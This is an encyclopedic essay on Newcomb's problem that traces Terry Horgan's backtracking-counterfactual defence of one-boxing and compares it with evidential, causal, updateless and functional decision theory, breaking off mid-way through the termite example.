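# Terry Horgan's backtracking counterfactuals and their relation to functional and updateless decision theory

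## Newcomb's problem and two ways to read "if I were to take one box" (1969 to 1981)

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of rational choice. A person chooses between one box and two after a reliable predictor has filled the boxes according to a forecast of that choice. Philosophers have disagreed since 1969 about which choice is rational. In 1981 the philosopher Terence (Terry) Horgan defended taking one box with an argument about counterfactuals, which are sentences of the form "if A were the case, B would be the case". He argued that "if I were to take one box, I would get a million dollars" is true once we let the past forecast vary with the choice. Two later theories, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory (2017), also favour one box and also let the forecast vary. Horgan was arguing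 against a theory of choice and a theory of counterfactuals that had only recently been combined, and how close he came to the later theories depends on the views he opposed.

### The problem and its two arguments

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick discussed it again in 1974, in a guest contribution to Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a second one, which holds $1,000. A being whose predictions you trust enormously has already predicted your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both or choose at random. You know all of this when you choose.

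The expected-utility argument favours taking only the opaque box, or one-boxing. The being has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will almost certainly get the million if you take only that box and $1,000 if you take both.

The dominance argument favours two-boxing, taking both. The money is either there or not, and on either supposition both boxes hold $1,000 more than one:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
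|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

*Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (Craig, 1987) recounts the details Nozick added to strengthen each side. To support taking one box, suppose everyone before you who took both boxes ended up with $1,000. You ought then to bet, at high odds, that you will too if you take both. To support taking both, suppose also that a friend can see into the opaque box through its transparent far side. Whatever the friend sees, they hope you will take both.

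Nozick reported in 1969 that people "seem to divide almost evenly" and that each half thinks the other silly. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem* compares this remark with a 2014 survey of professional philosophers, in which about 55% took a side and about 60% of those were two-boxers. Readers of *Scientific American* more often favoured one box, by 89 to 37 in the first 148 letters.

Many of those readers replied to the dominance argument that such reasoning is safe only where the acts make no difference to the probabilities of the states, and that here they plainly do. Nozick had considered this reply in 1969 and rejected it because of another case. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards scholarship. The man slightly prefers graduate school to professional baseball, but choosing graduate school would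 be evidence that he carries the gene. Nozick called choosing baseball for that reason "perfectly wild", since the man's choice of career does not affect who his father is. He concluded that an act must influence a state, and not just our estimate of it, before we may set dominance aside. But he told Gardner's readers that a clear case does not settle a hard one that resembles it, because whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently.

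### Two theories of choice and one formula

The two arguments grew into two general theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells a person to choose the act that would be the best news. It weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act, which Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, writes as

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × D(S),

where S ranges over the possible outcomes and D(S) is how desirable each one is. Since a full box is very probable given one-boxing and very improbable given two-boxing, EDT favours one box. The accuracy required is slight. If money is all that matters and its value does not tail off, one box comes out ahead as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, a cutoff that many of Nozick's correspondents worked out for themselves.

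Causal decision theory (CDT) tells a person to choose the act with the best expected effects, and to hold fixed whatever the act does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts the difference in terms of probabilities: both theories let the probabilities of outcomes depend on the act, but in CDT that dependence must be causal and not merely evidential. To turn this into a rule for calculation, Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, replaced the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual:

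U(A) = Σ P(if I did A, outcome O would result) × V(O).

Here V(O) is the value of the outcome O. The formula does not contain the word "cause". In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow argues that nearly all the founders of causal decision theory stated it in counterfactuals, though they differed over how to interpret them. What the formula recommends therefore depends on when a sentence such as "if I took one box, I would get a million" is true. Functional decision theory later kept the same general formula but used a different kind of "if".

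### Lewis on what would have been

The Princeton philosopher David Lewis gave the most influential answer. He compared possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. On his account, a counterfactual is true if some world where both the "if" clause and the "then" clause hold is more similar overall to the actual world than any world where the "if" clause holds and the "then" clause fails.

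Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, counted the vagueness of similarity as a virtue. Depending on the conversation, we can properly say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, though we can't say both at once.

The vagueness matters most for the past. Suppose someone struck a match and it lit. If it hadn't lit, would it have been struck? Ordinarily we say yes, it would have been struck but failed to light, perhaps because it was damp. This standard reading keeps the past as it actually was up to about the time of the supposed change. But we can also reason from effect back to cause. Dry matches light when people strike them, so if the match hadn't lit, it wouldn't have been struck. On this backtracking reading, a different present would have required a different past.

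In Lewis's example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thought that we may rightly accept this second argument while someone is pressing it, but that we return to the standard reading as soon as the subject changes. He also noticed a grammatical sign of the shift to the second reading, where "would have to have been" comes more naturally than "would have been".

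Lewis worked out what kind of similarity produces the standard reading using the example of President Nixon pressing a nuclear button that he never in fact pressed. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a world that obeys them perfectly and in which Nixon presses the button must differ from ours throughout the past. Another world can match ours exactly until just before he presses it if a tiny "miracle" occurs, such as a few extra neurons firing in his brain. Lewis ranked the miracle world as closer to ours. His first priority was to avoid large and widespread violations of law, his second was to maximise the stretch of space and time in which the worlds match perfectly, and his third was to avoid small violations. He gave approximate resemblance little or no weight, however much we may care about it. He did allow the last moments before the change to differ, because a match lying a foot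 from the striking surface, for example, would have needed time to get there before someone could strike it.

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem you take both boxes, the predictor foresaw this, and the opaque box is empty. Under these priorities, the closest world in which you take one box has the same past as the actual world, including the forecast, until just before you choose. Then a few neurons fire differently, you take only the empty box and get nothing, and the predictor has made a rare mistake. On the backtracking reading, the predictor is right as usual in the closest world, so the forecast was different and the box is full.

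### The same formula, opposite advice

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time whichever choice people make, and let value be measured in dollars. On the standard reading the contents of the box stay as they are whatever you do, so a single probability p, your present estimate that the box is full, serves for both acts:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

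Two boxes are worth $1,000 more whatever p is. This is the dominance argument over again, in the notation of expected utility.

On the backtracking reading the contents vary with the act. If you were to take one box, there would be a 99% chance that the predictor had foreseen it, and likewise for two:

U(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

U(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

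Taking one box now has an expected payoff $979,000 higher than taking both, though only the sense of "if" in Gibbard and Harper's formula has changed. EDT gives the same figures because the conditional probability is also 99%, but it treats the choice as news, whereas this calculation uses a claim about what would have happened.

The value of p depends on what you expect yourself to do, whereas the predictor's accuracy measures how often the forecast matches the choice. Someone sure of taking both boxes should put p at 1%, and someone sure of taking one should put it at 99%.

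| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reading, p = 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Standard reading, p = 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Standard reading, p = 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Backtracking reading | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The two readings agree about the act you are sure you will perform. A committed two-boxer values two boxes at $11,000 on either reading, and a committed one-boxer values one box at $990,000 on either. The readings disagree only about the act you are sure you will not perform. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, a later defence of one-boxing, Gibbard and Harper accepted a strong form of this consequence. They considered the sentences "if I were to one-box I would get a million" and "if I were to two-box I would get just a thousand", and held that whichever one has a false "if" clause is itself false, even when the predictor never errs.

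Dorst thinks Gibbard and Harper were not entitled to this. He argues that someone who trusts the predictor must think it would be right in nearly all nearby possible worlds, since for all the chooser knows, any of them could be the actual world. He concludes that in the nearest world where you take one box, the forecast is correct and the box is full, so Gibbard and Harper's own rule favours taking one box. This argument moves too quickly, because a predictor can be right in nearly all nearby worlds and still be wrong in the nearest one where you choose otherwise. On Lewis's priorities, that is the world that copies your actual past and changes only your last-minute choice. To avoid this result, one has to rank the predictor's accuracy above a perfect match with the past, which amounts to adopting the backtracking reading.

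### Why two-boxers kept the past fixed

Lewis's account of vagueness allows both readings, so it does not determine which one a chooser should use. Any argument for the standard reading has to come from the theory of choice.

Gibbard and Harper's reason was that the million is already in place, or not, before the choice arises. They called a state causally independent of two acts when it would obtain given one act if and only if it would obtain given the other, and they took the contents of the box to be an obvious example. Dorst objects that a fact can depend counterfactually on an act without depending on it causally. If I went to the zoo today, it would have been true a year ago that I was a year away from going, yet my trip causes nothing last year. The objection to the definition is fair, but it gives one-boxers little help, because the fact about last year is partly about today. Lewis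 had limited his claim to statements entirely about the time in question, and a statement that money is in the box at a given time is entirely about that time.

Lewis's *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) holds that Newcomb's problem and cases like it show that a theory of rational choice needs causal distinctions. Lewis asks us to imagine being offered a small good while facing a great evil that we can do nothing about. Some earlier state, also outside our control, makes people more likely both to accept the good and to suffer the evil, so accepting is bad news. EDT favours refusing whenever accepting raises the probability of the evil by more than g/e, the value of the good divided by the badness of the evil. In Newcomb's problem the good is the extra $1,000 and the evil is missing the million, so the ratio is 0.001, while taking the thousand raises the probability of an empty box from 1% to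 99%. Lewis replied that refusing for this reason is "to play the ostrich", because it cannot remove the earlier state and only shields the chooser from the bad news.

This argument holds fixed whatever the act does not cause, whether or not it lies in the past. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis maintained that the prediction could come during the choice or after it, provided the choice has no effect on it. A replica of the chooser, put through a replica of the predicament, could even take the place of a prediction in someone's mind. The standard reading matters for choice because it reflects what the act causes. For Lewis this connection was close to a matter of definition, since he analysed causation as a chain of counterfactual dependences on the standard reading. On this view, a chooser who backtracks is no longer asking what the act would bring about.

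Even granting all that, one can ask why only what an act would bring about should count. The ostrich example persuades people who already share the causal intuition, but one-boxers can cite Nozick's caution about arguing from parallel cases. Ordinary English does not settle the matter. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that "if I had got up at six, I would have gone to bed at ten" sounds true of someone who insists on eight hours' sleep, though it concedes that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate the reading they need.

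Lewis contrasted the two camps' reasoning in another 1981 paper, "Why Ain'cha Rich?". He wrote that one-boxers go by the indicative conditional that if they take one box, they will be millionaires, while two-boxers go by the counterfactual that if they took only one, they would be a thousand dollars poorer. Craig takes this to mean that Lewis did not count Newcomb's problem among the special contexts that call for backtracking. Lewis's distinction also left one-boxers without a counterfactual of their own to appeal to, which Horgan disputed the same year.

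## Horgan's argument for one box and how he weakened it (1981 to 2017)

Lewis had held that counterfactuals are vague and that context settles how to read them. Horgan accepted this in "Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem" (*Journal of Philosophy*, 1981), but he argued that someone facing Newcomb's boxes is in a context that calls for the backtracking reading. Over the next three decades he answered critics, conceded some of their points and rebuilt the argument without counterfactuals. He still favoured taking one box, but in the end he could not show that a rational person must do so.

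### Choosing a reading by what the chooser is sure of

As Craig recounts it, the 1981 argument has five steps:

1. You trust the predictor so much that you are virtually certain its forecast matches what you will do.
2. This certainty does not rest on any belief about which choice you will make.
3. Worlds in which the predictor errs are therefore irrelevant to your decision.
4. So when you ask which world is closest, you should put the predictor's accuracy ahead of a perfect match with the past.
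5. The closest world in which you take both boxes is then one where the opaque box is empty, and the closest world in which you take one is one where it is full.

On that reading, taking one box has the higher expected payoff.

Step 4 reverses Lewis's ranking. Horgan's argument is about which reading to use for a particular purpose, and he was not saying that Lewis had misdescribed ordinary speech. The argument therefore still applies if Gibbard and Harper stipulate the standard reading, because one can ask why that stipulation should guide a chooser.

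Horgan thought that one-boxers could defend their reading by citing the chooser's confidence in the predictor, which does not presuppose either reading, and that two-boxers had no comparable argument for theirs. Two-boxers can point out that you would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whether the opaque box is full or empty. But that is true only if the contents stay the same whichever act we suppose, which is the standard reading they are trying to defend.

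Step 5 doesn't follow directly from your confidence that the forecast is right in the actual world. You will perform only one of the two acts, and that confidence doesn't directly show what would have happened had you performed the other. The argument has force because you are still deciding. Either act might turn out to be the actual one, and you expect the forecast to match whichever it is. Two-boxers can accept all of this and still deny that anything follows about the act you end up not performing.

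Critics such as the philosopher J. L. Mackie objected that one-boxing makes sense only if the choice causes the earlier forecast. Horgan agreed that the contents of the box do not causally depend on the act, but claimed that they depend on it in another way. He held that this other dependence matters at least as much, and clearly takes precedence in what he called the limit case, where the chooser is completely certain that the forecast is correct. A backtracking counterfactual need not describe a cause. When we say that if Jim asked Jack for a favour today, there would have to have been no quarrel yesterday, we don't mean that his asking would prevent the quarrel. Craig gives a different answer for the case where the predictor is God. He argues that the chooser's act makes it true that they will choose one box, and God knows all truths, but making a proposition true is not causing anything.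 That answer does not carry over to a predictor who works from evidence about the chooser's character.

The backtracking reading has an awkward consequence. Someone who has taken one box and found the million has to say that they would not have got $1,001,000 by taking both, although that sum was in front of them. The friend in Nozick's example, who can see into the opaque box, seems to know that they would have. Craig replies that a well-informed friend who saw the million would not hope that you take both boxes, but would be glad that you are about to take one. Even if you could see the million yourself, he thinks, you would know that it would turn out to have been a hallucination or in some way unreal if you were to take both boxes. Many people will take that as a reason to reject the reading.

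### Levi, Eells and the stalemate

The philosopher Isaac Levi accused Horgan of confusing two probabilities. A predictor can be right about most of the people it expects to take both boxes, and about most of those it expects to take one, even if most people who take one box were expected to take both. Suppose it forecasts two boxes for a million people and one box for ten, and 90% of each group do as forecast. Then 100,009 people take one box, but only nine of them find $1 million, so they get about $90 on average. The 900,001 who take both boxes get about $1,001 on average.

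Horgan replied in "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate" (1985). He conceded the point about probability and made his assumptions explicit: almost everyone who took both boxes got $1,000, almost everyone who took one got the million, and the chooser knows this. He would stipulate these conditions if anyone doubted that they belonged to Newcomb's problem. Richmond Campbell, who co-edited the volume containing the reply, complained that a problem with so much built into it can no longer test a principle of choice. But Nozick had already supposed much the same about earlier players, and those conditions still don't determine which counterfactuals should guide the chooser.

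The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that Horgan's reasoning was circular. Horgan had said that the chooser is virtually certain the predictor has not erred, and that this certainty is independent of any beliefs about which act the chooser will perform. Eells took this to mean that whichever act the chooser performed, he would end up with either $1,000 or the million, which already assumes the backtracking reading. Horgan replied that Eells had misread him, since he meant independence from beliefs about the act, not from the act itself. The chooser's certainty follows from premises that do not mention how likely either act is, and the claim involves no counterfactual. This reply succeeds against the charge of circularity and became the basis of Horgan's later work.

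Eells also offered two-boxers their own rule, under which the closest world may differ from the actual one only in ways the act causes. One-boxing would then need backward causation after all. Horgan replied that this rule needs a defence as much as the standard reading does, since it assumes that only causal dependence matters.

Horgan nevertheless concluded that the debate was a "hopeless stalemate". He had asked two-boxers to justify the standard reading without relying on counterfactuals, but he came to think they could consistently refuse. They can say that one ought to use that reading when deciding, admit that this amounts to saying one ought to take both boxes, and hold that both statements are true.

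Craig thinks this conceded too much. Since the dispute is about how to read counterfactuals, he finds it reasonable to require a defence that does not use them. He also supports Horgan with a payoff table that he takes from Ferejohn, in which the columns show whether the forecast is right:

| | Forecast correct | Forecast incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

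Neither act is better in both columns, so neither dominates, and confidence in the predictor favours taking one box. But the table alone does not justify that choice, because its columns are fixed independently of the act only on the backtracking reading. If the box is already full and its contents do not vary with the act, taking one box would make the forecast correct and taking both would make it incorrect.

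### What lies in the chooser's power

The 1985 essay also approached the stalemate in terms of power. *Against Newcomb*, a blog post by thiagovscoelho (2025), quotes two arguments from the essay, both based on the idea that only outcomes within your power should matter.

According to the two-boxer, the contents of the opaque box determine which two outcomes you have the power to reach. Whether that box is full or empty, taking both boxes gets you the better of the two.

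The one-boxer starts from what you know in the limit case, which is that you will either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take one and get the million. This follows from facts that leave open which you will do, so Horgan argued that you lack the power to make the forecast false. You do have the power to perform either act. You therefore have the power to get the million by taking one box and the power to get $1,000 by taking both, but not the power to get $1,001,000.

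A two-boxer will object to the move from "I know that I won't falsify the forecast" to "I lack the power to falsify it". Craig himself insists on this difference when he defends free will. He argues that if God foreknows my choice, it follows that I won't choose otherwise, but it doesn't follow that I couldn't. Horgan needs a sense of "power" that holds fixed what you know about the match between act and forecast, while the two-boxer holds fixed the contents of the box. Horgan admitted that he saw no way past this stalemate either.

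To make the one-boxer's sense more vivid, Horgan described a hungry prisoner who is to die the next day. One box holds a delicious meal. The other holds a note that will set the prisoner free, if the being predicted that the prisoner would take only that box. The prisoner is certain that the prediction is correct. Horgan guessed that most two-boxers would "swallow hard" and leave the meal. Craig takes the case to show that two-boxers' refusal to justify their reading could lead to their deaths, but by their own account taking the meal cannot affect whether the prisoner goes free, because the note is already either there or not. The example is better evidence of what people would do than of what they should do, since, as thiagovscoelho objects, frightening stakes do not make an act rational.

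John Martin Fischer, a philosopher of free will, developed the two-boxer's idea of power into an objection to the debate over how to read the counterfactuals. He first made it in his 1994 book *The Metaphysics of Free Will* and defended it in *Newcomb's Problem: A Reply to Carlson* (2001). Fischer allows that the backtracking counterfactuals may be true. But he holds that you can only do things that extend the actual past, so only worlds that share that past bear on your reasons for acting. Whether or not the predictor put the million in the box, its contents are the same in every world you can now bring about, and you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. This gives a dominance argument for taking both boxes, whichever counterfactuals are true.

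Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on Backtracking and Newcomb's Problem*, called the argument ingenious but unsuccessful. He argued that if you have an option, and a certain world would be actual if you took it, then you can bring that world about by taking the option. Since you can take one box or both, the backtracking counterfactuals imply that a world with a full box and a world with an empty one are both open to you, which Fischer denies. Otherwise, the worlds open to you would depend on which option you choose, which Carlson found very implausible.

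Fischer answered with the case of a man who cannot bring himself to pick up a snake because of a childhood trauma. If he picked it up, that would show the trauma had never happened, but he has no access now to a world without it. So the closest world in which someone performs an action may not be one they have access to.

The example does not quite answer Carlson's point, because the man cannot choose to pick up the snake, and Carlson was writing about options that the chooser has. Fischer could defend his distinction without the snake, but he would still be asking you to choose by the payoff of a world that, on the counterfactuals he has granted, would not result from your choice. Suppose the box is full and you are about to take only that one. Fischer says that you can take both, and that in the world you can reach by doing so you get $1,001,000. Yet he also grants, for the sake of argument,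 that if you did take both you would get $1,000. Horgan argued in 1981 that you should ignore the $1,001,000 world, because the predictor errs in it. Fischer does show that accepting the backtracking counterfactuals does not by itself commit anyone to one-boxing, since Horgan also needs the claim that those counterfactuals should guide choice.

Fischer's objection applies only to a predictor that is always right but could have been wrong. He and Craig both favour taking one box when the predictor could not have been wrong. Craig argues that in that case there is no possible world in which you take both boxes and find the million, so even the standard reading supports taking one box.

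### Knowledge in place of counterfactuals

Horgan returned to the problem in "Newcomb's Problem Revisited" in 2015 and expanded the essay for his collection *Essays on Paradoxes* (Horgan 2017), where it follows the 1981 and 1985 papers. The new version drops the counterfactuals and keeps the idea he had used against Eells, which he now calls act-independent knowledge. In the definition thiagovscoelho quotes, the chooser has this knowledge "in a way that does not depend on any evidence" about which act he or she will perform.

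In the limit case, the chooser has act-independent knowledge that the act will match the forecast, and in the ordinary case, that a match is extremely probable. On this basis, the one-boxer sets aside the outcomes in which act and forecast differ, which leaves $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

According to thiagovscoelho, Horgan held that a rational chooser may leave those outcomes aside, but no longer thought he could show that one must. He called the problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", meaning a conflict between principles that are each part of practical rationality. Here, maximising expected utility favours taking one box, while dominance favours taking two. The publisher's summary of *Essays on Paradoxes* likewise describes the ordinary concept of practical rationality as containing standards that can directly conflict. This concedes more than the stalemate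 of 1985 did, because a stalemate leaves open that one side is right but cannot prove it, while an antinomy means that the two-boxer is following a genuine norm of rationality.

Horgan still said that he would take one box, and his reason was regret. A one-boxer will regret leaving behind $1,000, while a two-boxer will very probably regret being the kind of person the being expects to take both boxes. Horgan strongly preferred to have the first regret and the million. He said this preference wins the "psychological tug of war" for him, but he did not present it as proof that two-boxers are irrational.

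thiagovscoelho accepts Horgan's description of the problem but argues that nobody can have the knowledge it requires. To know that I will act as predicted, I would have to know what the forecast was and what I will do, and the latter is evidence about my act. The post considers one alternative, a mechanism linking whatever produces the forecast to whatever produces the act. If the mechanism settles my act regardless of my deliberation, there is nothing for me to decide. If it leaves my deliberation effective, then once I take that deliberation into account, I can no longer be sure that the forecast will match. The post concludes that anyone who believes they are facing Newcomb's problem should give up the belief.

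The first step is mistaken, because people often know that two things match without knowing what either is like. Someone who photocopies a letter without reading it knows that the copy has the same words as the original. A long record of correct forecasts could support the same kind of belief about the boxes. The argument about mechanisms also overlooks that a predictor might be accurate because it foresees how people deliberate, including how they think about the payoffs. My deliberation would then still determine what I do, and the record would still be good evidence of a match if earlier players had reasoned about the same choice.

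A more modest worry remains, which is that the record may be weak evidence about my own case if I reason in a way that no earlier player did. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever face Newcomb's problem, but it does not show that act-independent knowledge is impossible. Maitzen and Wilson had reached a similarly sweeping conclusion by a different argument in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*. They argue that the circumstances supposed to define the problem generate a regress, so the problem is ill-formed and has no solution.

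### How far Horgan's view is from evidential decision theory

EDT also recommends one box because of the predictor's record, which raises the question of whether Horgan's view is EDT restated. Dorst raises a similar question about Gibbard and Harper. He concludes that people attracted to their approach must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or stop explaining causal decision theory in terms of counterfactuals. The comparison with EDT fits Horgan better, since he openly adopted the reading that produces EDT's figures. His reply to Levi brings his view even closer to EDT, because the conditions he added fix the same conditional probabilities that EDT uses.

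Nozick's case of the inherited disease is a good test of Horgan's 1981 argument. Suppose that people with the gene for the disease nearly always choose graduate school and people without it nearly always choose baseball. The son might reason as Horgan did. He is virtually certain that his career will match his genes, whichever career he chooses, so he sets aside the worlds where they differ. He concludes that if he were to choose baseball, he would not have had the gene. He therefore chooses baseball, the choice that Nozick called "perfectly wild".

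Horgan's argument can avoid this problem by relying on act-independent knowledge, together with the tickle defence, which thiagovscoelho discusses. Suppose the gene affects the son's choice only by making him like the idea of academic life. He already knows whether he likes it, so his choice gives him no further evidence about the gene. If he does like it, and this makes it 90% likely that he has the gene, then the chance that his career matches his genes is 90% if he goes to graduate school and 10% if he plays baseball. He cannot be confident of a match without evidence about which career he will choose, so he lacks the act-independent knowledge that Horgan's argument needs. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the chooser expects the prediction to match the choice either way.

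Horgan avoids the wild advice this way, but defenders of EDT can use the same argument. Once the son knows his own inclinations, the gene is equally probable whichever career he chooses, so under EDT he should also choose the one he prefers. In 1981 Horgan justified one-boxing by what would have happened, whereas EDT justifies it by what the act is evidence for. That difference largely disappears in 2015, when he gives up the counterfactuals. He still differs from EDT in claiming that dominance is also a genuine norm of practical rationality, even where it conflicts with expected utility.

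## How updateless and functional decision theory treat the choice (2009 to 2017)

While Horgan was giving up counterfactuals, writers on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, were building theories of choice on a new kind of counterfactual. They asked what would happen if a person's way of deciding gave a different result, not just if the person acted differently. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT). In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) developed a similar idea into a rival to EDT and CDT.

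### Choosing the output of a program

Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, a program called S. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. To choose well, it has to work out what would follow if it returned Y on input X rather than some other output.

When S returns Y for input X, that output affects any program that calls S with X. It also affects any program that calls a different subroutine, if that subroutine always gives the same output as S. Wei Dai treats the physical world as one more program, in which S may run in several places. In Newcomb's problem, S runs in the chooser's head, and S or an equivalent program runs in the predictor's model of the chooser. Returning "one box" therefore determines both the choice and the prediction.

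The agent does not know which program describes its world, so it chooses in three steps:

1. It starts with a list of programs that might describe the world, and a utility for each way they could run.
2. On receiving X, it estimates how those programs would run if S returned each possible output. Wei Dai leaves this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition", because he regarded uncertainty about mathematics as an open problem.
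3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

An ordinary Bayesian agent would first discard the worlds in which it would not have seen X. A UDT agent keeps them at their original probabilities, which is why the theory is called updateless. Keeping them often makes no difference, because what S returns on X usually has no effect in a world where nobody runs S on X. Suppose the agent is scored on how accurately it predicts draws from an urn of five red and five white balls. Its best policy is to give the proportion of red balls among those that remain, as a Bayesian would. The two methods diverge when something in the worlds the Bayesian discards depends on what S would have done on X.

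### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case of this kind. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, so paying will bring you nothing.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both CDT and EDT advise against paying. Once you know the coin landed tails, handing over $100 neither causes a gain nor is evidence of one. UDT recommends paying, because it evaluates the choice by the odds before the toss:

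EU(pay) = 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

EU(refuse) = $0

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* points out that 0.5 was the probability of heads before Omega tossed the coin, whereas you are deciding afterwards. The calculation therefore shows that, before the toss, you would have wanted to be someone who pays, but people disagree about whether that is a reason to pay now.

Paying can be the better plan even if Omega is fallible. The coin is fair and $100 is 1% of $10,000, so paying is the better plan whenever it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

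Wei Dai's 2009 version picked an output for one input at a time. In 2010 he changed it so that the agent picks a whole policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, E is a way the possible worlds could run, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the best f before considering any input, and then looks up what f returns for the input it has received.

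The change matters when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1 and another sees 2. Each must answer A or B, and both win a prize only if their answers differ. If the agent considers the number 1 by itself, neither answer looks better, but the policy "A on 1, B on 2" wins every time.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) appeared within a week of Wei Dai's post. It outlined the forerunner of FDT, a theory on which one chooses as though controlling the output of an abstract computation. In the 2017 version, a decision is the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an action. The agent asks which output of that function would give the best result.

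Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other will show 7336 too, even if the two differ in design and exchange no signals. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two physical systems "subjunctively depends" on a function when both systems compute it. Your decision and a reliable predictor's model of you are related in the same way, though the link is weaker if the model is imperfect.

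Correlation alone does not establish subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Subjunctive dependence also does not require a common cause, because two civilisations that had never met could build calculators that give the same answers. Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case, as when someone writes down what a calculator shows and would have written something else had the display been different.

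### One formula and three kinds of hypothetical

As Yudkowsky and Soares present them, all three theories use Gibbard and Harper's formula and disagree only about how to construct the hypothetical in which the agent performs an act. Writing x for what the agent has observed and V for the value of the outcome, they tell the agent to choose the act a that maximises:

- EDT: E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
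- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The "do" operation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable directly and recalculates only what lies downstream of it on a graph, G, of what depends on what. EDT doesn't use this operation, so everything correlated with the act changes with it. CDT applies it to the act, which changes only the act and its effects. FDT applies it to the output of the decision function, which changes everything that depends on that output. FDT also treats an observation as part of the function's input, not as a fact that rules out other worlds.

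For Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, the FDT calculation goes as follows:

1. The agent draws a graph in which the output of her decision function determines her act and also influences the forecast.
2. She sets the output to "one box". The forecast then matches with 99% probability, so the opaque box is probably full.
3. She sets the output to "both boxes". The forecast again matches with 99% probability, so the opaque box is probably empty.
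4. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as on Horgan's backtracking reading, so she takes one box.

The forecast varies with the choice, but nobody has to believe that the act sends a signal into the past.

An agent who knows that she follows FDT can be almost sure that the box is full, so taking both boxes seems irresistible. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she could take both only if her decision function returned "both boxes", and the predictor would then probably have foreseen it. They reject the dominance argument for a similar reason. They think it changes the act while holding the decision function fixed, which is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for a sum that still equals 7336.

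In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists do this. He says that when they suppose you take one box, they also suppose that your decision function returned "one box", and they hold only the forecast fixed. He is right that this involves nothing impossible, since a predictor who errs 1% of the time could have misjudged that function. The dispute is therefore about whether the forecast should vary with the function's output, as the calculator comparison assumes.

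### Smoking, termites and transparent boxes

In the smoking lesion problem, FDT agrees with CDT that the agent should smoke. Smoking is harmless in this imaginary world, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives fatal cancer to 99% of those who have it, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and survival $1,000,000. Simple EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. The problem has the same structure as Nozick's case of the inherited disease.

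Gibbard and Harper had argued that nobody can consistently take one box and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion does not. On the FDT graph, the chance of cancer is the same whatever the function returns, so smoking is better. To support the distinction, they argue that a follower of CDT would commit to taking one box if she could do so before the prediction, but would see no point in committing not to smoke.

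Their full calculation has a complication. The lesion works through the agent's tastes, so she must not know what her own tastes are, and the expected gain from smoking is only $1,000 times the probability that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is contrived, and that the tickle defence can rescue EDT here. They advise philosophers to abandon the example and offer a different one. Your house may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends you a letter only if exactly one of these is true:

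- you have no termites, and you will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter
- you have termites, and you will not pay

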